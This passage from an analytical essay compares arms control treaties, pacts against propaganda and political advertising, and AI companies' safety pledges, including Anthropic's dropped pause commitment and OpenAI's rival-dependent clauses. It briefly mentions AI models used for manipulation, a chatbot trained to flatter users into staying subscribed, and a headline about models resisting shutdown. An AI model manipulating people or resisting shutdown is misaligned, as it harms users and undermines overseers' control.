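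The INF negotiations also fit this pattern. The American side first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would be free to visit its own most secret factories. The final treaty gave inspectors less access. A sensor at the factory gate could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. But Soviet leaders had also stopped believing their generals' warnings about inspection, which was partly a political change under Mikhail Gorbachev, so it is hard to say how much the sensor contributed.

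The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder test of Coe and Vaynman's theory, and one they do not attempt. Germ weapons are small, easy to disguise and likely to be near other secrets, so the theory predicts no agreement. States signed one anyway, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union. In the model a deal exists only if nobody arms, so the theory was right that there would be no effective agreement, though it did not predict the signing. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk, which also supports the theory.

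The theory explains less about the agreements on ozone and DNA research. It correctly predicts that monitoring refrigerant production would be acceptable, because the production figures reveal little of use to an enemy. At the Asilomar meeting on DNA research, nobody feared attack.

The model also explains how agreements begin better than it explains how they collapse. In the model, a state that detects cheating responds at once, but the United States waited five years after publicly alleging a violation before it left the INF Treaty. NIPP (2026), a defence think tank, complains that Washington typically avoids acting on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. NIPP is a longstanding critic of arms control, but Downs and colleagues cite similar evidence from the 1920s and 1930s, when the United States missed most of Japan's naval violations and domestic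 politics discouraged it from answering the ones it knew about.

### Ships, software and chips

Coe and Vaynman judge that warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons with a similar impact, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian ships. A capability is harder to monitor if it is small, can be produced quickly or at many sites, or resembles something innocent, and all of these are true of software.

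AI also depends on hardware, which is physical, like a ship. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through their narrow supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. But unlike a battleship, which has one purpose, the same chip can run a translation service or train a dangerous model. Developers may also be able to spread one training run over several groups of about 5,000 chips, so inspectors would have to watch fairly small sites.

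AI inspections would also expose secrets, and one proposed remedy resembles the INF sensor. Two governments could test a model inside a protected part of a chip that runs only code both have approved, so that neither sees the other's data. Scher and Thiergart suggest physical inspection until chips are secure enough for this, but Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse that kind of access.

Gan's model of an AI pause leaves out this problem and assumes that the only downside of monitoring is the resources it uses. If inspection also makes a country easier to attack, the country would accept less of it, and a pause that can last 18.9 months in the model might fail much sooner.

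### Would the parties have held back anyway?

Famous treaties are a poor sample of attempts to stop a race. People remember the naval limits of 1922 better than the failed talks about aircraft. Even when states did sign a treaty, good compliance may mean only that the promises were easy to keep.

Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member whose district cut its orchestra's rehearsals by 75 percent. She hears no more wrong notes at its concerts than at those in a rival district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra may have switched to easier music. They call a treaty deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would otherwise have done, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishment. In their example, two countries would each charge 100 percent tariffs without a treaty. The threat of a two-period trade war is enough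 to enforce a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of a permanent one cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37 percent, because as cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits.

They were answering a group of scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. These scholars argued that breaches usually come from vague wording, lack of money or skill, or unexpected social change, so they recommended settling disputes, helping the offender and making every state's conduct more visible. The Chayeses thought visibility could work without punishment, because a state that expects to be found out expects to gain less from cheating.

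Selection is a serious problem for several of the five cases, because countries may have agreed to limits they would have kept to anyway. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the convention required it to give up almost nothing. In the 1920s, voters in several countries were tired of military spending, according to a U.S. Navy history, and some of the cancelled battleships might never have sailed even without a treaty. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Downs and colleagues accept that the INF missile cuts look deep, but they doubt that past Soviet behaviour shows what a government near collapse would have done without a treaty.

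They also call the Montreal Protocol shallow, citing work by Scott Barrett and others which found that most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification, and that polluters were already willing to make them. This is persuasive about the first target, a 50 percent cut, but less so about the complete phase-out. The phase-out went well beyond what governments had been prepared to sign in 1987, though better substitutes had made it cheaper by the time they agreed to it. The trade bans may have mattered most for countries that had not planned to cut at all.

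Russia provides the best evidence for the Chayeses' view. In 1995 it told the other parties that it would miss the following year's deadline for ending CFC production. It was late because its economy had collapsed, not because it was trying to gain an advantage. Other governments paid to close its factories, and production stopped a few years after the deadline. But the parties also restricted Russia's CFC exports until it complied.

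That approach would not have worked on Biopreparat, whose managers had the money and understood the rules. Vague wording also does not explain why the reported weights of the Atago and the Gorizia were too low. Downs and colleagues point out that the Washington treaty was unusually ambitious and unusually prone to violations, as their argument predicts. An agreement to stop short of the most powerful AI would probably be deep in their sense, since companies are spending heavily to build it. The high rate of compliance with easier treaties is therefore weak evidence that such an agreement would hold.

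## Historical record: pacts against propaganda, deceptive campaigning and advertising

While the naval powers were limiting their warships, diplomats at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, were trying to limit propaganda, an effort they called moral disarmament. In 1931 Poland suggested punishing people who published false and biased reports, and setting up an international tribunal to discipline journalists (Nordenstreng and Seppä, 2024, *Collaboration of the press in the organisation of peace*). Newspapers guarded their independence, and the League never settled what to ask of them, but it did produce a treaty about radio.

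### The broadcasting convention of 1936

Twenty-eight states signed the League of Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1936). Each government promised to stop stations on its territory from inciting disorder in another member country, inciting war, or harming international understanding with statements the broadcasters knew or should have known were false. Stations also had to correct such statements quickly and check international news before broadcasting it, especially in a crisis.

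The rule against inciting disorder applied even to true statements, so a station could break it by accurately telling foreign listeners what their own government had done, if the news was likely to start a revolt. To that extent, the convention protected governments from each other rather than protecting listeners from deception.

If diplomacy failed to settle a dispute, the parties had to go to arbitration or an international court. The text contained no penalty, and a state could leave on a year's notice.

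The states that mattered most were missing from the convention. The League of Nations' *Final Act* (1936) does not list Germany, Japan or the United States among the governments at the conference. Italy took a prominent part but withdrew its delegation the day before the signing, as the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936) reported. The Soviet Union signed, but declared that the convention created no formal obligations between states without diplomatic relations, and did not ratify it until the 1980s. The dates in the United Nations' official list of parties, *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, show that only 12 of the 28 signatories had ratified when war broke out in September 1939.

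Hostile broadcasting continued. Fenwick (1938), in *The Use of the Radio as an Instrument of Foreign Propaganda*, described reports that an Italian station at Bari was urging Arabs under British and French rule to rebel. Time reported that Berlin's official radio accused the Czechs of mass murder during the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938. Britain was a party to the convention but remained free to answer such broadcasts. A British minister told Parliament that the convention's main undertakings applied only between signatories, and that the rest prohibited factual falsehoods without affecting "the right of propaganda" (Hansard, 1937).

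Signatures from the absent states might not have prevented the failure. Whitton points out in *The Problem of Curbing International Propaganda* that Mussolini had separately promised to stop propaganda against Britain, and Hitler to stop slandering Austria, and that both broke their promises. Whitton also blames vague definitions. A ban on propaganda for war is hard to apply because governments present most wars as self-defence. An article about terrible conditions in a foreign country might count as subversion if the writer hoped to cause an uprising, but that motive is hard to prove, and the article may be true.

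Narrower agreements sometimes worked better. In 1949 a former Haitian colonel used radio stations in the Dominican Republic to call for a revolt in Haiti. The Organization of American States intervened, and the two governments agreed not to tolerate such activities on their territory. Whitton considers agreements between two countries most useful when propaganda is itself a cause of their dispute.

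A later United Nations convention, opened for signature in 1952, replaced punishment with a right of correction. A government that objects to a false or distorted news dispatch can send its own version to the country where the dispatch appeared. That country must release the reply to the press within five days. If the country does not, the UN Secretary-General publishes the reply. Nobody has to rule on who is telling the truth, and the reply has some chance of reaching the people who read the original. But by early 1965 only seven states had ratified the convention.

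In the 1980s the Soviet Union and several of its allies joined the 1936 treaty, while Australia, Britain, France and the Netherlands gave notice to leave. France said its new broadcasting law did not appear compatible with the treaty. The Soviet government refused to let another party take it to court without its consent, and reserved the right to take "any measures" to protect its interests. It could therefore accuse foreign stations of breaking the treaty's rules without having to prove it in court.

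### The People's Pledge

In January 2012 Scott Brown, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger, agreed to keep outside groups' advertisements out of their race. Two years earlier, American courts had allowed such groups to raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they acted independently of the candidates, so a candidate could not simply order a friendly group to stop.

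Brown and Warren signed a pledge that penalized the candidates themselves for outside groups' advertising. If a group ran a television, radio or internet ad supporting one of them or attacking the other, the candidate it helped had to give half the ad's cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. The candidates warned the groups in a letter, "Your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help." A candidate had three days to pay, and the campaigns did their own monitoring, according to Fandos in *Warren, Brown Sign Pledge to Regulate Third-Party Advertisements*.

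The penalty was only half of what an outside group spent, but a candidate's money was harder to replace and could buy more airtime per dollar. If a group spent $1 million attacking Brown, Warren would lose $500,000. Federal law let a person give a candidate at most $2,500 for the 2012 general election, so Warren would have needed 200 donations of that size to replace the money, while an outside group could take the whole million from one donor. Stations also had to offer candidates their lowest rates in the last weeks before the election but could charge outside groups more. If a group paid twice the candidate's rate, its $1 million would buy no more airtime than the $500,000 Warren gave up.

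Outside groups had been attacking both candidates on air. They stopped after the signing, according to GBH (2012), a Boston public broadcaster. Two groups then tested the pledge with fairly small advertising purchases that helped Brown. The larger was a radio advertisement by the oil industry's trade association, and Brown's campaign paid about $35,000 to charity in response. Sitaraman (2016), a legal scholar, judges that the agreement kept outside groups off television, radio and the internet in what was then the most expensive Senate race in history.

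Common Cause, which campaigns for limits on political money, compared the contest with other hard-fought Senate races that year. Outside groups accounted for roughly a tenth of spending in Massachusetts, nearly half in Ohio and more than 60 percent in Virginia and Wisconsin. Common Cause was promoting the pledge, and candidates who can raise plenty of money themselves may be more willing to sign one, so the pledge may not explain the whole gap. The abrupt halt in January is better evidence that the pledge worked.

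The pledge did not make the campaign more honest. It penalised advertisements by outside groups, even accurate ones, but left the candidates free to run misleading ones themselves. Brown's campaign could attack Warren over her claim to Native American ancestry without paying anything. The pledge also allowed sabotage, because a group that disliked Warren could have run a weak advertisement in her favour to make her pay. The candidates promised only to work together to close such loopholes.

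Few later candidates copied them. Two Democrats, Ed Markey and Stephen Lynch, signed a version of the pledge for a 2013 Massachusetts Senate primary and extended it to direct mail, according to Common Cause's *Citizens United Snubbed by Renewed Peoples Pledge*. Markey's Republican opponent in the general election, Gabriel Gomez, refused to sign, and GBH (2013) suggested that the pledge might have cost Brown his seat. By the summer of 2014, candidates had reached only a few agreements that year, including one among three Democrats running for governor of Rhode Island, according to WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014).

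Brown himself declined to sign a pledge with the incumbent, Jeanne Shaheen, when he ran for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014. HuffPost's *Scott Brown Touted His 'People's Pledge'* recounts that he had proposed the idea to Warren and was still praising it shortly before that campaign began. A candidate who expects more outside help than the opponent gives up an advantage by signing, but proposing a pledge carries little risk, since a refusal embarrasses the opponent. This may explain the dramatic increase in proposals that Public Citizen's *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014* (2014) reported, and why so few became agreements.

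The Institute for Free Speech's *The People's Pledge Gimmick* (2015) also objects on principle, arguing that people have a constitutional right to pool their money and speak about candidates, and that the pledge is bad for voters. The pledge may indeed keep voters from hearing something true that neither candidate wants to mention. The argument is weaker where outside groups only repeat what the campaigns already say.

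### Cigarettes on television

In the 1960s American cigarette companies spent heavily on television advertising, partly to take smokers from one another. If those efforts cancelled out, the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, and a law could free them from it even if they didn't trust each other.

After a complaint from a lawyer, John Banzhaf, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 1967 that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also give airtime to the case against smoking. Two years later the cigarette companies offered to stop broadcast advertising together if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress instead passed a ban, which ended cigarette advertising on radio and television on 2 January 1971.

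According to Federal Trade Commission figures, the companies' total spending on advertising and promotion fell from $361 million in 1970 to about $252 million in 1971. It stayed near that level for two more years, then rose to $307 million in 1974 and $491 million in 1975. After inflation, the 1975 total was close to the 1970 total, although a change in the reporting categories makes the comparison rough. The law had ended the companies' competition on television, but they kept competing for customers through magazines, newspapers, billboards and promotions, much as navies turned to cruisers when they could no longer build battleships.

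Two studies suggest that the companies gained. Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin reported in 1988 that investors had treated the ban as good news for tobacco shares. Woodrow Eckard found in 1991 that competition between brands weakened after the ban and that profit margins rose. Both results support the objection that the ban protected incumbents, because a new brand has trouble becoming known without television advertising. Brands could still change rank, however, and Marlboro kept growing to become the best-selling American cigarette in the mid-1970s.

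Smoking rose in the first years after the ban. Cigarettes smoked per American adult had dropped from about 4,280 in 1967 to 3,985 in 1970, while the anti-smoking messages were on the air, but by 1973 the figure had risen to about 4,150. Stations had been required to balance cigarette advertisements with free airtime for anti-smoking messages, so when the advertisements ended, most of that airtime ended too. James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the messages had reduced smoking by more than the advertisements had increased it. Incomes, prices and health news were also changing, so the rise after 1970 does not prove that the ban backfired. But the ban, which saved the companies money, also removed most of the messages that were probably helping smokers to quit.

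### Promises about AI in elections

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections. It covered convincing AI-made audio, video and images that fake what a candidate or official looks like, says or does, or that mislead people about how to vote. It did not cover written text. The companies made eight commitments, such as developing ways to trace AI-made content, trying to detect it on their platforms and telling the public about their policies. Midjourney, the maker of a popular image generator, did not sign at the launch.

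The accord required companies to respond appropriately to deceptive fakes, but not to remove them all, while respecting satire and political expression. Each company judged its own response. In July 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared a video there in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. The video's maker had labelled it a parody, but Musk's post left out the label. No one had authority to decide whether X's handling of the post breached the accord or whether the video was acceptable as satire. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, reviewed the accord in 2025 and criticised its lack of any mechanism for holding the companies to their promises. Companies could report in general terms what they had done, and outsiders had little means of checking.

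Europe-wide political parties, which are federations of national parties, signed a code of conduct in April 2024, before the elections to the European Parliament. They promised not to spread deceptive content that faked candidates or officials, with or without AI, and to label AI-generated material. But the national parties run most of the campaigning. AI Forensics, a research group, found dozens of AI-made images in French parties' campaigning that year, none of them labelled. A missing label is easier to prove than an intention to deceive, if someone can show that AI made the image, but the code set no penalty for breaking it.

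National parties have since made similar promises. In December 2024, six German parties agreed to label AI-made content and not to use deepfakes to make opponents appear to say things they hadn't said. The far-right Alternative for Germany, which finished second in the election two months later, was not among them. Like the 1936 convention, the agreement did not include a rival whose conduct the others had reason to worry about.

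### Who can complain

| Pact | Can outsiders see the forbidden act? | Penalty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting convention, 1936 | They can hear the broadcast, but not what the broadcaster knew | None | Arbitrators or a court, if diplomacy failed |
| Right of correction, 1952 | Yes, a published dispatch | Publication of a reply | Nobody has to rule on the facts |
| People's Pledge, 2012 | Yes, an outside group's advertisement | Half the cost, within three days | The two campaigns |
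| Cigarette advertising ban, 1971 | Yes, any cigarette advertisement on air | Fines | Federal courts |
| Munich accord, 2024 | Often, but intent to deceive is disputable | None | Each company |
| European parties' code, 2024 | Often, if they can show that AI was used | None | Nobody with power to punish |

The People's Pledge and the cigarette ban were the most effective at stopping the act they named, because viewers could recognise a breach without judging whether the message was misleading. But neither did much about deception, because each covered only that act and left campaigns or companies free to mislead people in other ways.

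Rivals are useful enforcers when manipulation hurts them. A candidate will look for videos his opponent has fabricated of him and complain about them. If both candidates exaggerate the same danger, or every company plays down the same risk, only the audience is harmed, so no party to the pact has a reason to object.

A truce can even leave the audience worse informed. In the 1950s cigarette brands competed by advertising low tar and nicotine, which reminded smokers that cigarettes might be dangerous. The Federal Trade Commission considered the claims unreliable and in 1960 persuaded the companies to drop them. The economist John Calfee later argued that this spared the industry from advertising its own product's risks. The commission allowed tar and nicotine figures again in 1966. Banzhaf's complaint shows that a member of the audience can sometimes challenge advertising when rivals will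 not, but he relied on a broadcasting rule backed by a regulator. Voters have no comparable right under the People's Pledge, the Munich accord or the European parties' code.

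## Pledges by AI companies from 2018 to early 2026

The election accords required little of the technology companies that signed them. Some of AI companies' safety promises would require much more, because a company that kept them might have to stop training its best model or help a competitor.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

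Companies seldom promise to help a competitor win. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race usually gets safer when fewer teams take part and when they care less about losing. OpenAI offered both when it promised to help a competitor, and it asked nothing of rivals in return.

But OpenAI would decide whether the condition had been met. Suppose another laboratory claimed a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could reply that the estimate was too high, that its own project was closer, or that the other laboratory was too careless to deserve help. The two might also disagree about what counts as AGI, which the charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". And the other laboratory would have to show a competitor how far it had got. Until the condition was met, OpenAI had reason to keep racing, since it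 also wrote in the charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as part of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 left the promise out. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written earlier in April that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Sharing it might make losing the race less frightening but, unlike the charter's promise, would not reduce the number of companies racing.

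### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and sixteen companies had signed by mid-2024. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13 percent. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60 percent, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

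A zero may mean that a company guards its model weights badly, or only that it does not describe its security publicly. A high score is also weak evidence of careful conduct. OpenAI kept its promise to test its models when it tested GPT-4o, but it reportedly did so in a single week, and the commitments set no minimum for testing. The study found that the commitments often did not make clear what a company had to do to comply. It also found that the White House had set up no mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done.

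A promise made to a particular outsider is easier to check, because the outsider can tell without an inspection whether it has received what it was promised. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

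### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would state the thresholds at which it considered a risk "intolerable", and would not develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The details were due before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

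METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has kept track of the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories that had not published one by December 2025:

| Status in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
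| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The companies in the last row were ten months late, and the commitments set no penalty for that. Others only just made the deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the days before the French summit or as it opened. xAI published a draft and said it would finish a revised version within three months, but did not finish it until August. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so they could keep this part of the promise without doing anything new.

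Publishing a framework is much easier than abandoning a model that fails it. The commitments do little to ensure that a company would abandon such a model, because each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. A company whose new model is about to cross a threshold can stop, or it can decide that the threshold was wrong and change it. Outsiders can see the change, but they can't easily tell whether it was due to better evidence or commercial pressure.

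### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was a set of if-then commitments. Anthropic wrote in the original version, quoted by PC Gamer, that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

The policy seems to have made a difference. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, which include software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Explaining a later revision of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credited it with pushing the company to build these safeguards and said the burden had been reasonable.

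Even then, Anthropic was adjusting its obligations as they came due. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it brought in ASL-3, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the threats it was worried about did not depend much on theft. That may be right, but Anthropic's own rules allowed it to make such changes without outside consent.

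In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause, citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive had told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

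Anthropic gave three more specific reasons in its announcement. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

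Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, report a further reason. A company that must stop work if it admits that a model has crossed a threshold has an incentive not to admit it. This is a serious problem for any if-then commitment in which the developer runs the test, because a promise to pause can lead the developer to report its results less honestly, and outsiders rely mostly on those results.

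Critics mostly worried about the change's effect on promises in general. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered safety promises from AI companies worthless. He also asked why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report that admits to a high risk and then justifies releasing the model would alarm people much less.

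Williams and Freund viewed Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge more favourably when they considered the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but it believed that this would leave the field to less careful companies. It could have kept the pledge and later used an exception, but this would have tempted it to play down the risk. Instead, it dropped the pledge openly and promised more disclosure in exchange, including a published report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund preferred this option, partly because they had never thought that Anthropic was likely to pause.

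The pledge had also been weaker than many people believed. In a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for letting people think the pledge was binding.

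The 2026 change is therefore hard to call a breach of the policy, which Anthropic had always been free to rewrite. The change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had also signed. In Freshfields' summary, the promise not to develop or deploy had no exception for careless rivals. But by Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" when it changed the policy, so it never had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Nobody knows whether it would have paused if the pledge had required it.

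### Promises that depend on rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had adopted a clause that openly made its safety requirements depend on what rivals did. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". The clause still drew criticism, and Fortune (2025) sought a response from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

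Anthropic's 2026 policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, which in the February version meant models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | Evidence that Anthropic needs | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
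| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it works much better, at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises do not cover the case that matters most in a race, when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor with a highly capable model is careless. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised by July 2026, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which is reassuring about its intentions but does not commit it to pausing.

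Clauses like these are defensible because they let a developer promise restraint without the risk of being the only one to hold back. A company that knows it won't keep an unconditional promise also does better to make a conditional one it intends to keep.

Whether the clauses work that way depends on what a company does when it can't tell what its competitors are doing. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and would lower them only if competitors fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If companies could see what the others were doing, the two versions might lead to much the same result. But they mostly can't, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition holds. In those cases it will now carry on with the weaker safeguards,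 whereas under the old version it would have kept the stronger ones.

OpenAI's clause is safer in this respect, because its requirements stay in force until OpenAI has confirmed that a rival has released something dangerous. But it carries a different risk. Suppose safeguards can be scored from 0 to 10, four developers are at 8, and a fifth releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. If the four all have OpenAI's clause, each may drop to 4 and remain more protective than the offender. Each may also judge, correctly, that its own change adds little to the danger the offender has already created, much as each player in the uncertain-threshold experiment did little harm by holding back one chip. But the four changes together could add a great deal of danger, and everyone's safeguards would then depend on those of the worst developer.

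If two developers both kept to the requirement to stay more protective, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could go below the other. The decline would have to start with a rival that has no such rule. Several developers could be that rival, including the signatories of the Seoul commitments that never published a framework.

Neither company's clause does much to deter a careless rival. In a self-enforcing agreement, the threat to stop cooperating works because the offender would suffer if it were carried out. A company that ignores safety to get ahead may not mind much if OpenAI weakens its safeguards, and may even welcome it. These conditional commitments therefore mainly protect the companies that make them. They would be more useful if an independent body decided whether a rival had fallen short, and if companies had to restore their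 safeguards once the rival improved.

Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026. The companies may have loosened their commitments in response to each other, but they may also have been responding to the same commercial and political pressure. Williams and Freund worry more that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could next copy its weaker commitments without the extra disclosure.

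### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of several dangerous abilities. Its highest level for persuasion, "Critical", described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, none of which is persuasion.

OpenAI said it excluded persuasion because persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm. To count, a danger now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through measures such as its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

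Critics told Fortune that OpenAI had made a mandatory test for disinformation voluntary. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepted that society has to respond to many of the problems with persuasion, but argued that OpenAI still has to do its part.

The persuasion experiments give some support to both sides. Even the most persuasive AI fell far short of being able to convince almost anyone of anything, and most of its effect faded, which fits OpenAI's view that the harm is not irreversible. But the experiments also show that persuasion can be measured, and slightly shifting the views of several million people might well do severe harm. OpenAI also had something to gain from removing the persuasion category. It had rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness as medium in 2024, and the old framework would have barred it from releasing a model that remained one level higher after safeguards.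 Nothing suggests that this was its motive, but the category was close to restricting releases when OpenAI removed it.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are part of the same effort. When Google DeepMind (2026) presented them, it explained that as AI becomes part of everyday life, "we need to know it can't be misused to harmfully manipulate people".

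The threshold is still vague. Gemini 3 Pro changed more minds about public policy than written cards did, but it is unclear under the definition whether the difference was substantial. The threshold also concerns misuse of a model by customers or thieves, so a company that trained its own chatbot to flatter people into staying subscribed would probably not cross it.

Google DeepMind called the threshold "exploratory" in March 2026 and kept it in the next version of its framework, released on 17 April, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a model's possible hacking abilities and a break-in at another company prompted the decision. Neither has to do with persuasion. To promise each other not to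 build manipulative models, the two companies would first have to agree that manipulation is a risk that can hold up a release.

### Whether the pledges changed anything

Anthropic argues that its policy worked partly by setting an example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so. California, New York and the European Union have since put parts of the idea into law or official codes. If Anthropic is right, one company's voluntary promise led to binding duties for its competitors. That would be a considerable achievement, even though Anthropic later weakened the promise.

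The claim is difficult to test because there is no second AI industry without pledges to compare with this one. Comparing signatories with other companies doesn't help much, since companies that already cared about safety were probably more willing to sign, just as governments tend to join treaties that require little of them. Anthropic might have built its filters against weapons requests without a policy, for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. The best evidence that a pledge changed a company's conduct is the company's own statement that it did. Anthropic's statement has some credibility because the company admitted in the same announcement that other parts of the policy had failed.

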